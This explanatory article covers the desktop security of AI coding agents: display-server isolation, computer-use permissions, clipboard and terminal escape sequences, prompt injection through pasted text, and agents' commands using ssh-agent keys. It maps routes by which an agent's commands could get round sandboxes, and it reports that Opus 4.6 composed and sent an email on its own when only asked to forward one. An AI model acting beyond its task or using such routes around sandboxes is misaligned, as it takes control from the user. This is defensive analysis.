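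A sandboxed program that can open a window can still make that window look like a password prompt, under both Wayland and X11, so the sandbox does not address every point Stone made.

Stone's advice is hard to apply to a whole agent, because the user cannot know in advance whether the agent will read a web page containing malicious instructions. It is much easier to apply to the commands the agent starts. Compilers, search tools and most tests never open a window, so a sandbox can deny them access to the display with little disruption. A test that needs a window can use a separate X server with nothing else on it. Seaborn recommended Xpra, which runs programs on a separate X server and shows their windows on the user's own desktop.

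### How Wayland separates programs

Wayland combines the jobs of the X server and the window manager in one program, the compositor. Each application draws its own window in memory that it shares with the compositor, which assembles the windows into the screen image. The compositor normally sends each keystroke only to the application whose window has the keyboard focus. The core protocol has no request that lets an application read another's window or send it a keystroke.

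*The status of Wayland security* (Edge, 2014) reports that Wayland prevents an application from reading input meant for another, faking the user's input, or capturing all input for itself. Window contents were initially less secure because graphics software identified the shared memory holding them by a 32-bit number, and any program that guessed the number could read that memory. A newer method passes a file descriptor, a reference to an open resource that other processes cannot use unless they are given it. This replaces a form of ambient authority with access to one particular piece of memory. Mesa, the main open-source graphics library on Linux, supported the newer method in Wayland applications from November 2013.

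Wayland cannot protect an application from changes made outside the protocol. Edge notes that an attacker can still use an environment variable to make a Wayland application load extra code, which runs inside the application and can read all of its input. A command that can write to the user's startup files can likewise replace the terminal program. Wayland therefore does little against an agent's commands if they have the full rights of the account. A sandbox that protects those files still needs Wayland's separation, or no display connection at all, to keep commands from reaching other applications through the display server.

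Some programs, such as virtual keyboards, screen readers and screenshot tools, have good reasons to cross the boundary. Edge describes two ways of allowing this that the graphics developer Martin Peres proposed in 2014. The compositor could give particular programs fixed permissions, or it could determine what the user wanted at the time. Peres thought that Wayland needed both, and that users should be able to see which programs had extra permissions and withdraw them. The compositor could start the privileged programs itself and give each one an already open connection, so that it could identify which program made each request.

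The core Wayland protocol leaves each compositor's developers to decide which programs can capture the screen or control the mouse. Desktops therefore differ, and an administrator cannot assume that every Wayland session gives the same protection.

### The retirement of X11 sessions

Ubuntu announced in June 2025 that version 25.10, due that October, would no longer offer its standard GNOME desktop on Xorg. Ubuntu mentioned Wayland's stronger security and the work of maintaining two kinds of session. GNOME itself removed the X11 session from GNOME 50, released in March 2026 (reader's comment under LWN's *GNOME 50 released*, 2026).

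KDE Plasma followed with version 6.8, released on 14 October 2026 (KDE, *Plasma 6.8*, 2026). Holwerda reports in *KDE Plasma 6.8 released* (2026) that this version dropped X11 but that X11 applications remain usable. KDE explained the decision mainly as a way to speed up development (*Going all-in on a Wayland future*, 2025).

KDE developer David Edmundson reported in June 2026 that more than 95% of people using Plasma 6.6, a recent version, were on Wayland. In *EX-11*, he put the figure at about 76% when he included the many people still using Plasma 5.27, a version from 2023 that did not use Wayland by default.

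X11 sessions will therefore be around for years, mostly on older systems. KDE planned to support the X11 session in Plasma 6.7 into early 2027, and points people who still need one to AlmaLinux 9, which includes it and is supported until 2032. Ubuntu users can also install a different desktop that runs on Xorg. Users can usually tell which kind of session they have from the environment variable `XDG_SESSION_TYPE`, which is set to `x11` or `wayland`.

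### X11 programs on a Wayland desktop

Ubuntu, GNOME and KDE all kept Xwayland, an X server that runs under a Wayland compositor and displays the windows of X11 programs. The compositor treats Xwayland as another Wayland application. Xwayland does not normally receive keys typed in a native Wayland window and cannot read that window's contents, so X11 programs have the same limits.

X11 programs on a Wayland desktop have the same powers over one another as before, because they are all clients of one X server, Xwayland. A program connected to Xwayland can watch what the user types in another X11 program's window, capture that window or send it key presses. An agent's command can often connect too, because many Wayland desktops set `DISPLAY` so that X11 programs can find Xwayland.

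The risk depends on which of the user's programs still rely on X11. A command that reaches Xwayland may be able to type into an X11 terminal, even if the rest of the desktop uses Wayland, but it normally cannot type into a native Wayland terminal. It makes sense to use native Wayland versions of terminals, browsers and password managers, and to prevent sandboxed commands that need no display from reaching either Xwayland or the compositor.

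KDE also offers optional support for X11 global shortcuts and input emulation. Users of older automation tools may want these options, but they weaken the separation between X11 programs and the rest of the desktop. That is a good reason to leave the options off if agents can run X11 programs.

### Attempts to isolate X11 programs from each other

Some developers want to fix X11's trust model. In *RFC* (March 2025), Enrico Weigelt proposed an Xorg extension that would divide clients into any number of namespaces, much as Linux namespaces divide processes. Clients in separate namespaces could not see or affect each other, except that a parent namespace would have access to those below it. To avoid the crashes that the old Security extension caused, the X server would imitate a normal result instead of returning an error when a client asked for something forbidden. Someone pointed out in the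 thread that an X11 extension for Trusted Solaris, a high-security version of Sun's operating system, had returned false success messages for the same reason.

Ten days after the proposal, Weigelt reported that each namespace had its own copy-and-paste data. Each also had its own invisible root window, a stand-in for the desktop-wide window where X11 programs leave information for one another.

Weigelt soon released the work in XLibre, a fork of Xorg. *Xlibre 25.0 summer solstice release* (Weigelt, 2025) lists the extension, now called Xnamespace, among the most important changes. The 25.1 series also includes it, and the project declared that series stable on its first anniversary, according to Linuxiac's *XLibre Marks Its First Anniversary With Stable 25.1 Xserver Release*. A few smaller distributions have adopted XLibre. Artix Linux made it the default in April 2026 (Nestor, 2026, *Systemd-Free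 Artix Linux Sees First Release in 2026 with XLibre and PipeWire*), and Linuxiac's *Peppermint OS Starts Its Shift from X.Org to XLibre* (2026) describes tests in another distribution that September.

According to *Xnamespace extension v1.0*, XLibre isolates clients only if an administrator defines namespaces in a file and starts the X server with that file. The cookie a client presents determines its namespace, and the `root` namespace has no restrictions. A command that can read the `root` cookie therefore has all the usual powers of an X11 client, so Xnamespace, like the 1996 extension, needs a file sandbox to be effective against an agent.

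Phoenix, an X server that its developer is writing from scratch, would isolate programs by default. A screen recorder would have to ask the user's permission and could then record only the chosen window. A program that requested more than it was allowed would receive dummy data. The developer argues in *Phoenix* that X11's security problems are minor and can be solved without changing the protocol. The Trusted Solaris precedent gives this some support, but Phoenix is not ready for use and so far runs only simple applications inside another X server. The developer also suggests that it could one day replace Xwayland, which would give X11 programs on a Wayland desktop the protection from each other that they now lack.

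## How is an agent given control of the screen on purpose?

Some jobs, such as testing a Mac application or using a program with no command-line interface, need an agent that can see the screen, click and type. Vendors call this computer use. It gives the agent program the kind of access to other programs' windows that X11 gave every client and Wayland removed, but someone now has to agree to it. On Linux, the desktop prompts the user to approve a particular connection, while on macOS the user approves a particular program. Windows leaves most requests for approval to the agent program.

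Claude Code uses screen control as a last resort. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, it first tries a dedicated tool for the application, then a shell command, then its browser extension. Screen control is the slowest of the four methods and has the broadest reach.

### Linux: portals and libei

On Wayland, a program that needs to type into another application usually goes through a portal, a desktop service that performs sensitive operations for programs after consulting the user. Portals were designed for Flatpak, a system for distributing sandboxed Linux applications, but other programs can use them.

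Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* describes the portal that lets a program control a desktop. The program opens a connection and lists which input devices it wants to imitate, choosing from a keyboard, a pointer and a touchscreen. If it lists none, the request covers all three. It can also ask for the clipboard or, through a separate screen-capture portal, the contents of the screen. The desktop then typically shows a dialog where the user chooses which devices to share and, if the program asked to see the screen, which part of it to share.

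By default, the permission ends with the connection. The program can request permission that lasts until it exits or until the user revokes it. If the user agrees, the portal returns a token for restoring the connection later. Each token works once, and the restored connection comes with a new one. The dialog appears again if the user has revoked the permission or if a shared window no longer exists.

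This depends on each desktop's developers implementing it correctly. Szczygieł (2026) reported in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked* that KDE's portal issued a token even when the user had left the "restore" box empty, a bug KDE fixed in version 6.6.6. The portal also gave unsandboxed programs access regardless, until KDE's *RemoteDesktop* change removed that exception.

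Once the user has agreed, the program can send its input through libei, a library for emulated input. According to libei's *README.md*, the portal gives the program a direct connection to the compositor and then has no further influence. The compositor keeps control because it receives emulated input separately from real input and can identify which program sent it. It can show a warning while such input is active, discard keystrokes meant for a password prompt, or pause all emulated input when the screen locks. X11's XTEST extension has no useful equivalent. But libei only makes these precautions possible, and a compositor's developers may not have added them.

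A libei keyboard behaves much like a physical one, so its keystrokes normally go to whichever window has the focus. If a user shares a picture of one window along with a keyboard, the agent can see only that window but can normally type into others when they have the focus.

### macOS: three permissions and Apple Events

On macOS, an agent needs Screen Recording permission to see the screen and Accessibility permission to click and type. The user grants both in System Settings to the program that does the looking and clicking, and a part of macOS called TCC (Transparency, Consent, and Control) enforces them. Neither permission specifies which applications the program may look at or click on. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the macOS permissions let Codex operate applications, and Codex's own approvals determine which ones. If Codex failed to enforce those approvals, macOS would not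 necessarily stop it from using an application that the user had refused.

The Automation permission is narrower. It lets one application control another through Apple Events, the messages Mac applications use to send each other commands. People often send them from AppleScript, Apple's scripting language.

Claude Code's command sandbox blocks Apple Events by default. This breaks some ordinary commands, such as those that open a browser so that the user can log in. The `allowAppleEvents` setting restores them, but Anthropic warns that it "removes code-execution isolation". With the setting on, a sandboxed command can have macOS start another application outside the sandbox without any prompt. The Automation prompt still applies when the command tries to control an application that is already running, but this offers little protection if the command can start a new one. Claude Code ignores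 the setting in a project's own files, so a downloaded repository cannot turn it on.

A user can instead exempt only the command that opens files and applications, and Claude Code's usual permission rules then apply to each use. Anthropic points out that this command can open any program, including one Claude has just written, so the user needs to check what Claude is opening.

Companies that manage their employees' Macs could once grant apps the Accessibility permission without asking them. A developer on the Apple Developer Forums reports that macOS 27 replaced this with a prompt that has "Allow" already selected, which the employee can decline. Apple confirms that organisations can set default permissions for each application on managed Macs and that the older settings are deprecated. Administrators can therefore no longer assume that a managed agent has the permission, but an employee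 who accepts the default will grant it.

### Whose permission is it?

A permission for one program is useful only if the system can identify the program making the request. This is difficult when that program is an agent running in a terminal.

When a process on a Mac requests access to something protected, TCC looks for the application responsible for that process, usually by following the chain from child to parent. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) gives the example of commands run in Terminal, which get Terminal's privacy settings. Qt's *The curious case of the responsible process* describes a small test application that tries to read the user's calendar. The permission dialog names the test application if it was opened from the Finder, but names iTerm if it was started from that terminal program.

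In its instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to check that the terminal application is listed and enabled if the Screen Recording prompt keeps returning. Someone who thinks they are giving Claude access to the screen may therefore be giving it to the terminal and anything else they start there, such as a build script from a stranger's repository. TCC probably won't stop that script from capturing the screen, though a sandbox may.

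The rule has exceptions. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, an Apple support engineer explains that a child process can break the chain and that macOS does not always follow the chain as expected. In another thread, *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, the same engineer calls the details complex and subject to change. Developers of agent programs should not base a security boundary on these details.

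Using a desktop application for computer use helps somewhat, because the permission is then listed under the agent's name and the user's terminal doesn't need it. Commands started by the desktop application may still count as part of that application. People who prefer the command line could use a separate terminal application for the agent and give the permissions only to that one.

Linux has a similar problem. GNOME's *Using Portals with unsandboxed apps* explains that a portal identifies a Flatpak application from a file in its sandbox, but infers the identity of other programs from the name under which the system's service manager started them. If a program was started from a terminal, the portal gets an empty name, and some dialogs then refer only to the "requesting app". A program can register a name itself, which makes the dialog more readable, but the name then comes from the program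 asking for access. GNOME also notes that unsandboxed programs could bypass portals entirely.

### Windows: integrity levels and private desktops

Every Windows process has an integrity level, such as low, medium or high. A process cannot write to an object with a higher level, even if the file permissions would allow it, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Programs can also operate each other's windows by sending them messages, but Windows blocks most messages and simulated keystrokes sent from a lower level to a higher one. This protects a program running as administrator but does little for the user's editor, browser and terminal, which normally run at medium level, the same level as an unsandboxed agent.

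OpenAI considered running Codex's commands at low integrity, a level below that of the user's programs. But the commands had to write to the project folder, so OpenAI would have had to mark that folder as low integrity, which would have let any other low-integrity program write to it. Wiesen judged this riskier than giving narrow file permissions to Codex's sandbox alone.

Windows can maintain several desktops, each with its own set of windows, and programs can send window messages only within their own desktop. OpenAI's Codex used to run sandboxed commands on the user's desktop, which exposed the user to fake windows and interference with input. *Use a private desktop for Windows sandbox instead of Winsta0\Default*, a change to the Codex code, gives these commands a new desktop at each launch. Even if Codex cannot create a private desktop, it uses the shared one only if the user turns the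 protection off. OpenAI's *Windows* recommends doing so only for compatibility.

Vaughan (2026) writes in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* that the private desktop stops commands from sending keystrokes to the user's desktop and from reading the clipboard. The clipboard claim is doubtful, since Windows keeps one clipboard for each window station, which is a group of desktops.

The private desktop is no longer the default in every version of Codex's sandbox. It is off by default when Codex uses Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a newer Windows system for containing agents that Codex began supporting in August 2026, according to a list of OpenAI's code changes published by Navigara. Anyone who switches to MXC should check which desktop the commands run on. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands on native Windows, so its commands share the user's desktop unless the user runs it inside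 the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

MXC has two main forms. Process isolation restricts a command's files and network access but still runs the command in the user's environment. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account with its own desktop, clipboard and input devices, so the agent can't type into the user's windows and its actions can be told apart from the person's in the system's records. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which don't work for an agent that has to click on things.

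Codex's computer use feature works on the user's real desktop. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* reports that OpenAI added the feature to Windows in May 2026 and that it moves the user's pointer in the foreground. According to Anthropic, its desktop application needs two system permissions on macOS, but on Windows the user only has to turn on a single switch in the application. Windows users therefore see only the agent program's own prompts.

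### What the agent programs ask

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a guide to its assistant for office work, says that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". The main limit is a prompt asking the user to approve each application. In Claude Code, the prompt also shows any extra access Claude requests, such as to the clipboard, and how many other applications will be hidden while Claude works. The prompt warns that approving a terminal is equivalent to giving Claude shell access, and that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file.

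Even after approval, an agent may have only partial control of an app. Claude can see browsers but not click in them, and can click in terminals and code editors but not type. This click-only limit still leaves some risk in code editors, where clicking a "Run" button can start a program outside the command sandbox. OpenAI is stricter about terminals and does not let Codex's computer use operate them or Codex itself, because that could bypass Codex's security policies. Codex also cannot approve security prompts or authenticate as an administrator.

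Anthropic's Cowork guide lists trading platforms as blocked by default, but its Claude Code documentation puts them in the view-only group. Users who want to keep Claude out of a trading platform can add it to the list of denied applications rather than rely on the default.

The permissions differ in what they cover and how long they last:

| Permission | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
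| Linux remote desktop portal | Chosen input devices and, optionally, chosen screen contents | One connection, unless the user agrees to more |
| macOS Screen Recording and Accessibility | The desktop generally | Until the user withdraws it |
| macOS Automation | One application controlling another | Until the user withdraws it |
| Claude application approval | One application, at a fixed level of control | One conversation, or 30 minutes for tasks sent through Dispatch, Anthropic's remote assistant |
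| Codex application approval | One application | Until the user withdraws it, if they chose "Always allow" |

Some tools can limit access to a single window. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* describes a Mac agent whose user approves one application window, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says that ChatGPT's desktop application can attach a picture of only the front window to a chat. A single window is often closer to what the task needs than a whole application. Approving a mail program gives the agent every message in it. A browser may be signed in to dozens of sites, which will treat the agent's clicks as the user's own.

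Whatever the unit of approval, applications affect each other. Anthropic's example is a link in an email that opens in Chrome, which the user never approved. Claude Code can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view, but it can't stop the link from opening. Approving an application also doesn't limit what the agent does inside it. Opus 4.6, asked to forward an email, wrote the email itself and sent it. A prompt asking the user to approve the mail program would not have prevented this.

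The two companies' computer-use guides give no figures on how often people refuse these prompts or notice a bad request. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, users could either approve nearly every shell command, which was "inefficient and pesky", or give Codex full access. "Always allow" similarly lets users avoid repeated prompts for an application, and OpenAI advises choosing it only for applications they trust Codex to operate without asking.

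Prompts and supervision help least when the user is away. Since May 2026, Codex has been able to use a Mac with a locked screen for tasks that the user sends from a phone, according to MacRumors. Codex unlocks the Mac briefly for an active task, covers every display, and locks it again if someone touches the keyboard or mouse. These measures protect against a passer-by but not against a malicious web page that Codex reads during the task. OpenAI advises users to stay present for anything involving accounts, payments or credentials.

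Screen access can also leave behind files that other programs may be able to read. ChatGPT's optional Computer History feature keeps a record of what the user did in chosen applications. IT Brief Australia reports that, according to OpenAI, the feature's memory files are unencrypted and other programs under the same macOS account may be able to read them. A command without Screen Recording permission could therefore read information about what had been on the screen, unless its sandbox hides the folder containing those files.

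## What does a shared clipboard expose?

On desktop systems, all programs in a session share one clipboard so that people can copy text between unrelated programs, such as a password manager and a web browser. Even a program without permission to see the screen may therefore be able to read what the user last copied, usually without any visible sign.

A program that reads the clipboard may find a password, an access token or part of a private message. If the program is an AI agent, the text normally goes to the model as well.

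A program that writes to the clipboard can replace an account number or a command after the user has copied it. The user then pastes the replacement into a bank's website or an unsandboxed shell. A sandboxed command that can only write to the clipboard can't read secrets from it, but it may still get code to run outside the sandbox if the user pastes without looking.

### Who can read it on each system

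In X11, the program in which the user copied text holds that text and sends it to any other client that requests it. The X server does not check whether the user is pasting. Most X11 programs also share highlighted text through a second clipboard called the primary selection, so highlighting a password can expose it even if the user never chooses "Copy".

Under Wayland, the compositor normally offers the clipboard only to the application with keyboard focus. Clipboard managers, which keep a history of copied items, have to work in the background, so they use a separate protocol. Wayland's *Data control protocol* reserves it for a "privileged client", but each compositor's developers decide which programs qualify. Ser (2019), in *Clipboard manager use case*, pointed to wl-clipboard, a command-line tool, as a client for an earlier version of the protocol. On some desktops, then, an ordinary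 command can read the clipboard without keyboard focus.

In a February 2025 discussion of these rules on WineHQ, a developer of Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, noted that GNOME's compositor was not expected to support the protocol soon. The developer listed a temporary invisible window as another way to get the focus, so the focus rule is a weak barrier against a program that can open windows. A reply in the discussion confirmed that KDE's compositor restricts Flatpak applications' access to the protocol. An agent started from a terminal is not normally a Flatpak application, so that restriction probably does not cover its commands.

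9to5Mac reports that Mac applications have traditionally read the clipboard without notifying the user, whereas iPhones have shown a notice since iOS 14. In April 2025, Apple told developers in *AppKit updates* to prepare for a similar alert on the Mac. The alert appears when an application reads the clipboard, unless the user has just used a paste control. An application can check what kind of data the clipboard holds without triggering the alert. Users can let an application read the clipboard every time, block it, or have macOS ask.

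It is less clear how many Macs now show the alert. Apple's list of changes runs to June 2026 and still describes the alert as upcoming, but *Getting Started*, the guide to the clipboard application Text Catalyst, mentions a "Paste from Other Apps" setting on macOS 26 or later. Mac users can look for this setting under Privacy & Security in System Settings. For other permissions, macOS often treats a command as part of the terminal that started it. If it does the same for the clipboard, allowing the terminal to read the clipboard would also allow an agent's commands to read it.

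Windows lets desktop programs read the clipboard without prompting the user. A sandbox can block its processes from reading the clipboard by placing them in a job object, a Windows feature for managing processes as a group. MXC's session isolation avoids the problem by using a separate clipboard.

Browsers restrict web pages more than operating systems restrict installed programs. A page can generally read the clipboard only over a secure connection, and only if the user grants permission or confirms the paste. Writing to the clipboard is easier, usually requiring only a click, and a page can substitute its own text when the user copies something from the page. Browsers therefore protect secrets on the clipboard fairly well, but do much less to ensure that the text a user pastes is the text they saw when they copied it.

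### Passwords and clipboard histories

A clipboard history keeps a copied password available long after the user has pasted it. Windows and KDE Plasma offer one, and macOS 26 added one to Spotlight, its search tool. Version 26.1 expanded its settings, according to MacRumors' *Apple Expands Spotlight Clipboard Settings in macOS Tahoe 26.1* (2025), where one reader asked what happens to passwords copied from 1Password.

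Password managers can label an entry as a password so that histories leave it out. The design discussion in KDE's *[kwayland] Clipboard Manager protocol* requires KDE's clipboard history to respect such a label, which the password manager KeePassXC has attached since version 2.4.0. Windows has an equivalent label, and Mac developers follow an informal convention. Programs can ignore the label, though, and one designed to collect passwords can use it to find them.

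Many password managers also clear the clipboard after a short time. This helps against a program that reads the clipboard occasionally, but one that monitors it continuously gets the password as soon as the user copies it. Letting the password manager fill in the login form avoids the clipboard.

### Terminal output that reaches the clipboard

A command can sometimes set or read the clipboard without a clipboard tool. Some terminal programs support a control sequence called OSC 52, which printed output can use to set the clipboard or request its contents. The xterm documentation defines both operations. The terminal sends the requested contents back as input, as it does with replies to other queries.

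According to Dickey (2022), the maintainer of xterm, the feature began with a 2005 request from Joe Allen, who wrote the text editor JOE and wanted text selected in it to be available to other applications. The feature is particularly useful over SSH, because an editor on a remote machine has no other simple way to reach the clipboard on the user's computer. However, it gives the remote machine the same access, and the user may not trust that machine. Egmont Koblinger raised this objection in a 2018 GNOME bug report, when a user wanted the feature in GNOME Terminal.

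Terminals differ in what they allow by default:

- xterm blocks both reading and setting. Monnier (2015), in *X selection access in xterm (OSC 52)*, found this in its manual. Debian blocks xterm's other window operations too, as Cristau, in *Change the disallowedWindowOps default*, explains.
- kitty asks the user at every read. Because repeated prompts become tiring, kitty's *Copying all data types to the clipboard* describes how a program can request standing permission for one terminal.
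- Ghostty asks before reads but allows writes, according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify.
- WezTerm ignores reads and allows writes, according to a description quoted in a KDE bug report.
- Konsole, KDE's terminal, also allows only writes. In December 2025 it had no setting to turn them off, as sergeyprotserovca (2025), in *Please make OSC52 support configurable and opt-in*, complained.
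- st, a small terminal for X11, has blocked writes by default since a change by Posthuma (2020), in *config.def.h*.

Allowing only writes through OSC 52 stops programs from using it to read secrets on the clipboard, but they can still replace what's there. The Konsole user gave the example of someone who copies harmless text while connected to an untrusted machine, which then replaces it with a malicious command. The file manager far2l protects its own clipboard sequence differently, by permitting a read only if the user pressed Ctrl-C or right-clicked within the last five seconds. But people also press Ctrl-C in a terminal to interrupt a program, so the keypress doesn't always mean they intended to use the clipboard.

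Warp, a terminal with built-in AI agents, let terminal output read and overwrite the clipboard without asking the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48725* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and lists affected versions from April 2021 until a fix in May 2026. The fixed version refuses clipboard access unless the user turns it on. Pelaseyed's *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard* (2026) describes how the security company Superagent reproduced the flaw in the real application, where displaying prepared output was enough to trigger both operations.

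Pelaseyed points out that the output in such a terminal now includes text from the model and text relayed from every tool and web page. An agent program that filters control sequences out of command output should therefore also remove OSC 52 from everything else it relays. Neither INCIBE nor Pelaseyed reports how often anyone used the flaw against real users.

### Bracketed paste

A shell normally runs a line when it receives the newline at the end, so if the user pastes several lines, the shell may run the first ones before the user can read them. Bracketed paste prevents this in most cases. When the shell turns it on, the terminal puts a marker before and after pasted text, and the shell holds everything between the markers on the command line until the user presses Enter.

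Bracketed paste was originally a convenience. Text editors that indent new lines automatically would indent pasted code twice, and the markers around pasted text let editors avoid this. xterm introduced the feature in 2002, and Dickey's timeline shows support reaching the shells Bash in 2014 and zsh in 2015, and Windows Terminal in 2021. Both the terminal and the program running in it must support the feature.

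Dickey calls bracketed paste "nothing more than a clue" to the application and thinks people expect too much of it. One weakness is that the pasted text may contain the closing marker, and the shell then treats the rest as typing. Terminals can prevent this by removing control characters from pasted text. According to a reader's comment on LWN, xterm began doing so in 2013 and the library behind GNOME Terminal in 2015.

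Developers have continued to find gaps. In February, Davis (2026) reported in *paste-buffer writes raw escape sequences to pty, bypassing bracketed paste* that tmux, which runs several terminals in one window, did not filter what it pasted. The following month, NVD's *CVE-2026-26982 Detail* recorded that Ghostty, before version 1.3.0, let through control characters that could run commands in some shells. Most graphical programs do not display these characters, so a user who inspected the text before copying it could still miss them.

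Even when bracketed paste works, it only gives the user time to read the pasted text before running it. Dickey advises pasting text from an unfiltered source into a text editor instead of a shell.

### Pasting into an agent

When a user copies an error message, a bug report or a page of documentation into an agent's prompt, any prompt injection in that text becomes part of the user's message. This may make the injection harder to stop than one in a file that the agent opens itself. A safeguard that inspects tool results, such as the one Anthropic tested with Fable 5.1, would not necessarily examine the user's message, and a model has good reason to follow what the user writes.

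Checking the text before sending it to the agent does not always work, because a web page can add words to the copied text that the reader could not see on the page, and some agent programs show a long paste only as a short placeholder.

An agent program can use bracketed paste to distinguish pasted text from typing, and could then present the pasted text to the model as quoted material. But the markers that bracketed paste adds do not record where the text came from, and people often paste instructions they want the agent to follow, such as a task description from a colleague. Explaining in the prompt what the pasted text is and what the agent should do with it gives the model some basis for deciding whether to follow instructions in the text. Limiting what the agent can do after reading the text is a more dependable protection.

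The same problem arises when the agent itself reads the clipboard. Any program in the session may have put the contents there, including one that replaced what the user copied.

### Pasting from an agent into a shell

Anthropic says the usual command-line clipboard tools on macOS and Linux can fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the text never reaches the clipboard. Users can instead ask Claude to print the text in its reply and then enter `/copy`, which writes to the clipboard from the Claude Code process, outside the sandbox.

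This works well for writing to the clipboard, because the user decides when its contents change. But Anthropic presents the failure as a troubleshooting matter, not a security guarantee. Someone who needs to keep commands away from the clipboard should block access deliberately. On Linux, that mainly means preventing sandboxed commands from connecting to the display server, which clipboard tools rely on.

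What the user does with the copied text matters more. If the sandbox blocks a command, an agent may suggest that the user run it instead, and a user who pastes it into an ordinary terminal runs it without any of the sandbox's limits. Similarly, commands that the user types after an exclamation mark at Claude Code's prompt usually run outside the sandbox, even in the strict mode that prevents Claude from retrying its own commands unsandboxed.

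Apple added a warning about pasting malicious commands into Terminal in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026 according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* lists a "chat agent" among the places such a command might come from. Few developers will see the warning because, according to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, it appears only if the user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common developer tools, and the text comes from certain applications, such as browsers and messaging programs.

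The other protection covers developers too. When someone pastes a command into any terminal program, macOS tracks the processes the command starts, checks the network addresses they use against a list of known malicious sites, and can block behaviour typical of malware. This may catch a command that a prompt injection led the agent to suggest, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. The user still has to read the command before pressing Enter.

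## What can an agent do with keys it cannot read?

Developers often log in to servers and code-hosting sites with a private key instead of a password. If a key agent holds that key, an AI agent's commands can usually log in with it even when they cannot read the key file. A sandbox can block commands from reaching the key agent, but signing commits and pushing code may then fail.

### How ssh-agent works

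SSH keys come in pairs. The user gives the public key to each server and keeps the private key, usually in a passphrase-protected file. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, comes with a key agent called ssh-agent so that people don't have to type the passphrase at every login. The user unlocks the key once, and ssh-agent keeps it in memory. ssh-agent listens on a Unix socket, which other programs find through the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`.

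In *SSH Agent Protocol*, OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (2026) describes what a program can request from a key agent. The program can request a list of the public keys, choose one, and send data to be signed, and the key agent returns a signature. The protocol has no request for a copy of a private key.

Suppose a developer unlocks a key in the morning and later asks an AI agent to fix a bug and push the change to a code-hosting site:

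1. Git starts `ssh`, which connects to the site and finds ssh-agent through the inherited variable.
2. `ssh` prepares a login request containing an identifier for this particular connection, and sends it to ssh-agent.
3. ssh-agent signs the request with the key in its memory.
4. The site checks the signature against the developer's public key and accepts the push.

Nothing opened the private key file during the push, so hiding the file would not have prevented it. A malicious package that the AI agent installed could use the key agent the same way to log in to a production server that accepts the key.

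The SSH agent protocol does not authenticate programs. The IETF, which published it as an internet standard in May 2026 after many years of use, warns that a program that can reach a key agent can usually use its keys. ssh-agent makes its socket accessible only to the user's account, but according to its OpenBSD manual page, the socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user".

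Keeping the key unreadable still helps. A copied private key works from anywhere until every server stops accepting it, while someone who can only reach the socket needs a program running on the user's machine while the key is loaded. Even so, a single login may be enough to delete a database or set up another way in.

### Commit signatures

Key agents also sign Git commits. Code-hosting sites can mark a commit as verified if its signature matches a key that the author has registered. Git traditionally makes these signatures with GnuPG, an encryption program with its own key agent, gpg-agent, which can also replace ssh-agent. Git can use an SSH key instead. It then starts a program that reads the public key file and requests a signature from the key agent, according to *Sandbox troubleshooting*, Apache Magpie's guide to problems with Claude Code's sandbox.

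An AI agent that can reach the key agent can create commits with the developer's verified signature, even if the developer has never read them. The signature proves that the key signed the commit, but colleagues may assume that a person wrote or approved the change.

### Forwarding keys to another machine or a container

SSH agent forwarding makes a key agent available on a remote machine. The remote SSH server creates a socket and passes any requests back to the user's computer. The private key never leaves that computer, but anyone who controls the remote machine can use the key while the connection lasts. Miller's *SSH agent restriction* calls key agents a "frequently-exploited target" for this reason. Under the IETF standard, SSH software should not forward key agents by default, and users should not forward them to machines they don't fully trust.

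People who forward a key agent only to reach a second server through the first can use OpenSSH's ProxyJump option instead. It passes the connection through the first server without letting that server use the keys.

A machine or container where an AI agent works may run code from strangers, so it is hard to trust fully. Some container tools forward the key agent into it anyway. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* says that Docker's sandboxes for AI agents forward the host's SSH key agent. In *SSH Agent Forwarding broken*, a user reports that Microsoft's VS Code editor made 1Password's key agent available inside a container, while Google's Antigravity editor set `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` there but never created the socket. A reply to mintuhouse in *Gpg agent forwarding is broken in dev containers* says that the Cursor editor's container extension does not forward GnuPG credentials. A container that hides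 all of a user's files may still let commands log in as that user, so users have reason to check what their own tool forwards.

### What each restriction stops

By default, a key stays in ssh-agent indefinitely and works with any server that accepts it. The user can set restrictions when adding the key.

#### Expiry and locking

If a key has an expiry time, ssh-agent deletes it a set number of seconds after the user adds it. An AI agent working overnight can't use a key that expired in the evening, but it can still use the key during the day.

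The user can also lock ssh-agent with a passphrase. It then cannot be used to sign anything until someone enters the same passphrase. Locking is useful when an AI agent is working alone on a task that needs no keys, but impractical while the user is working too, because it blocks the user's own logins.

Locking ssh-agent had a flaw until August 2026. `ssh` marks forwarded connections so that ssh-agent can apply stricter rules to them, but a locked ssh-agent rejected the mark. A remote machine could then perform operations meant only for local programs and use keys despite their destination restrictions, according to the version 10.5 notes from OpenSSH (2026). Debian (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-73281 and fixed it in its development distribution on 31 August.

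#### Destination restrictions

Since version 8.9, released on 23 February 2022, OpenSSH has let users limit a key to particular servers, and to particular accounts on them (OpenSSH, 2022). When the user adds the key, OpenSSH looks up each permitted server's host key, which identifies the server, and passes it to ssh-agent. At login, `ssh` gives ssh-agent a statement signed by the server it has connected to. If that server is not permitted, ssh-agent refuses to sign the login request. A malicious program cannot get around this just by naming a permitted server, because it would need that server's signature for the connection.

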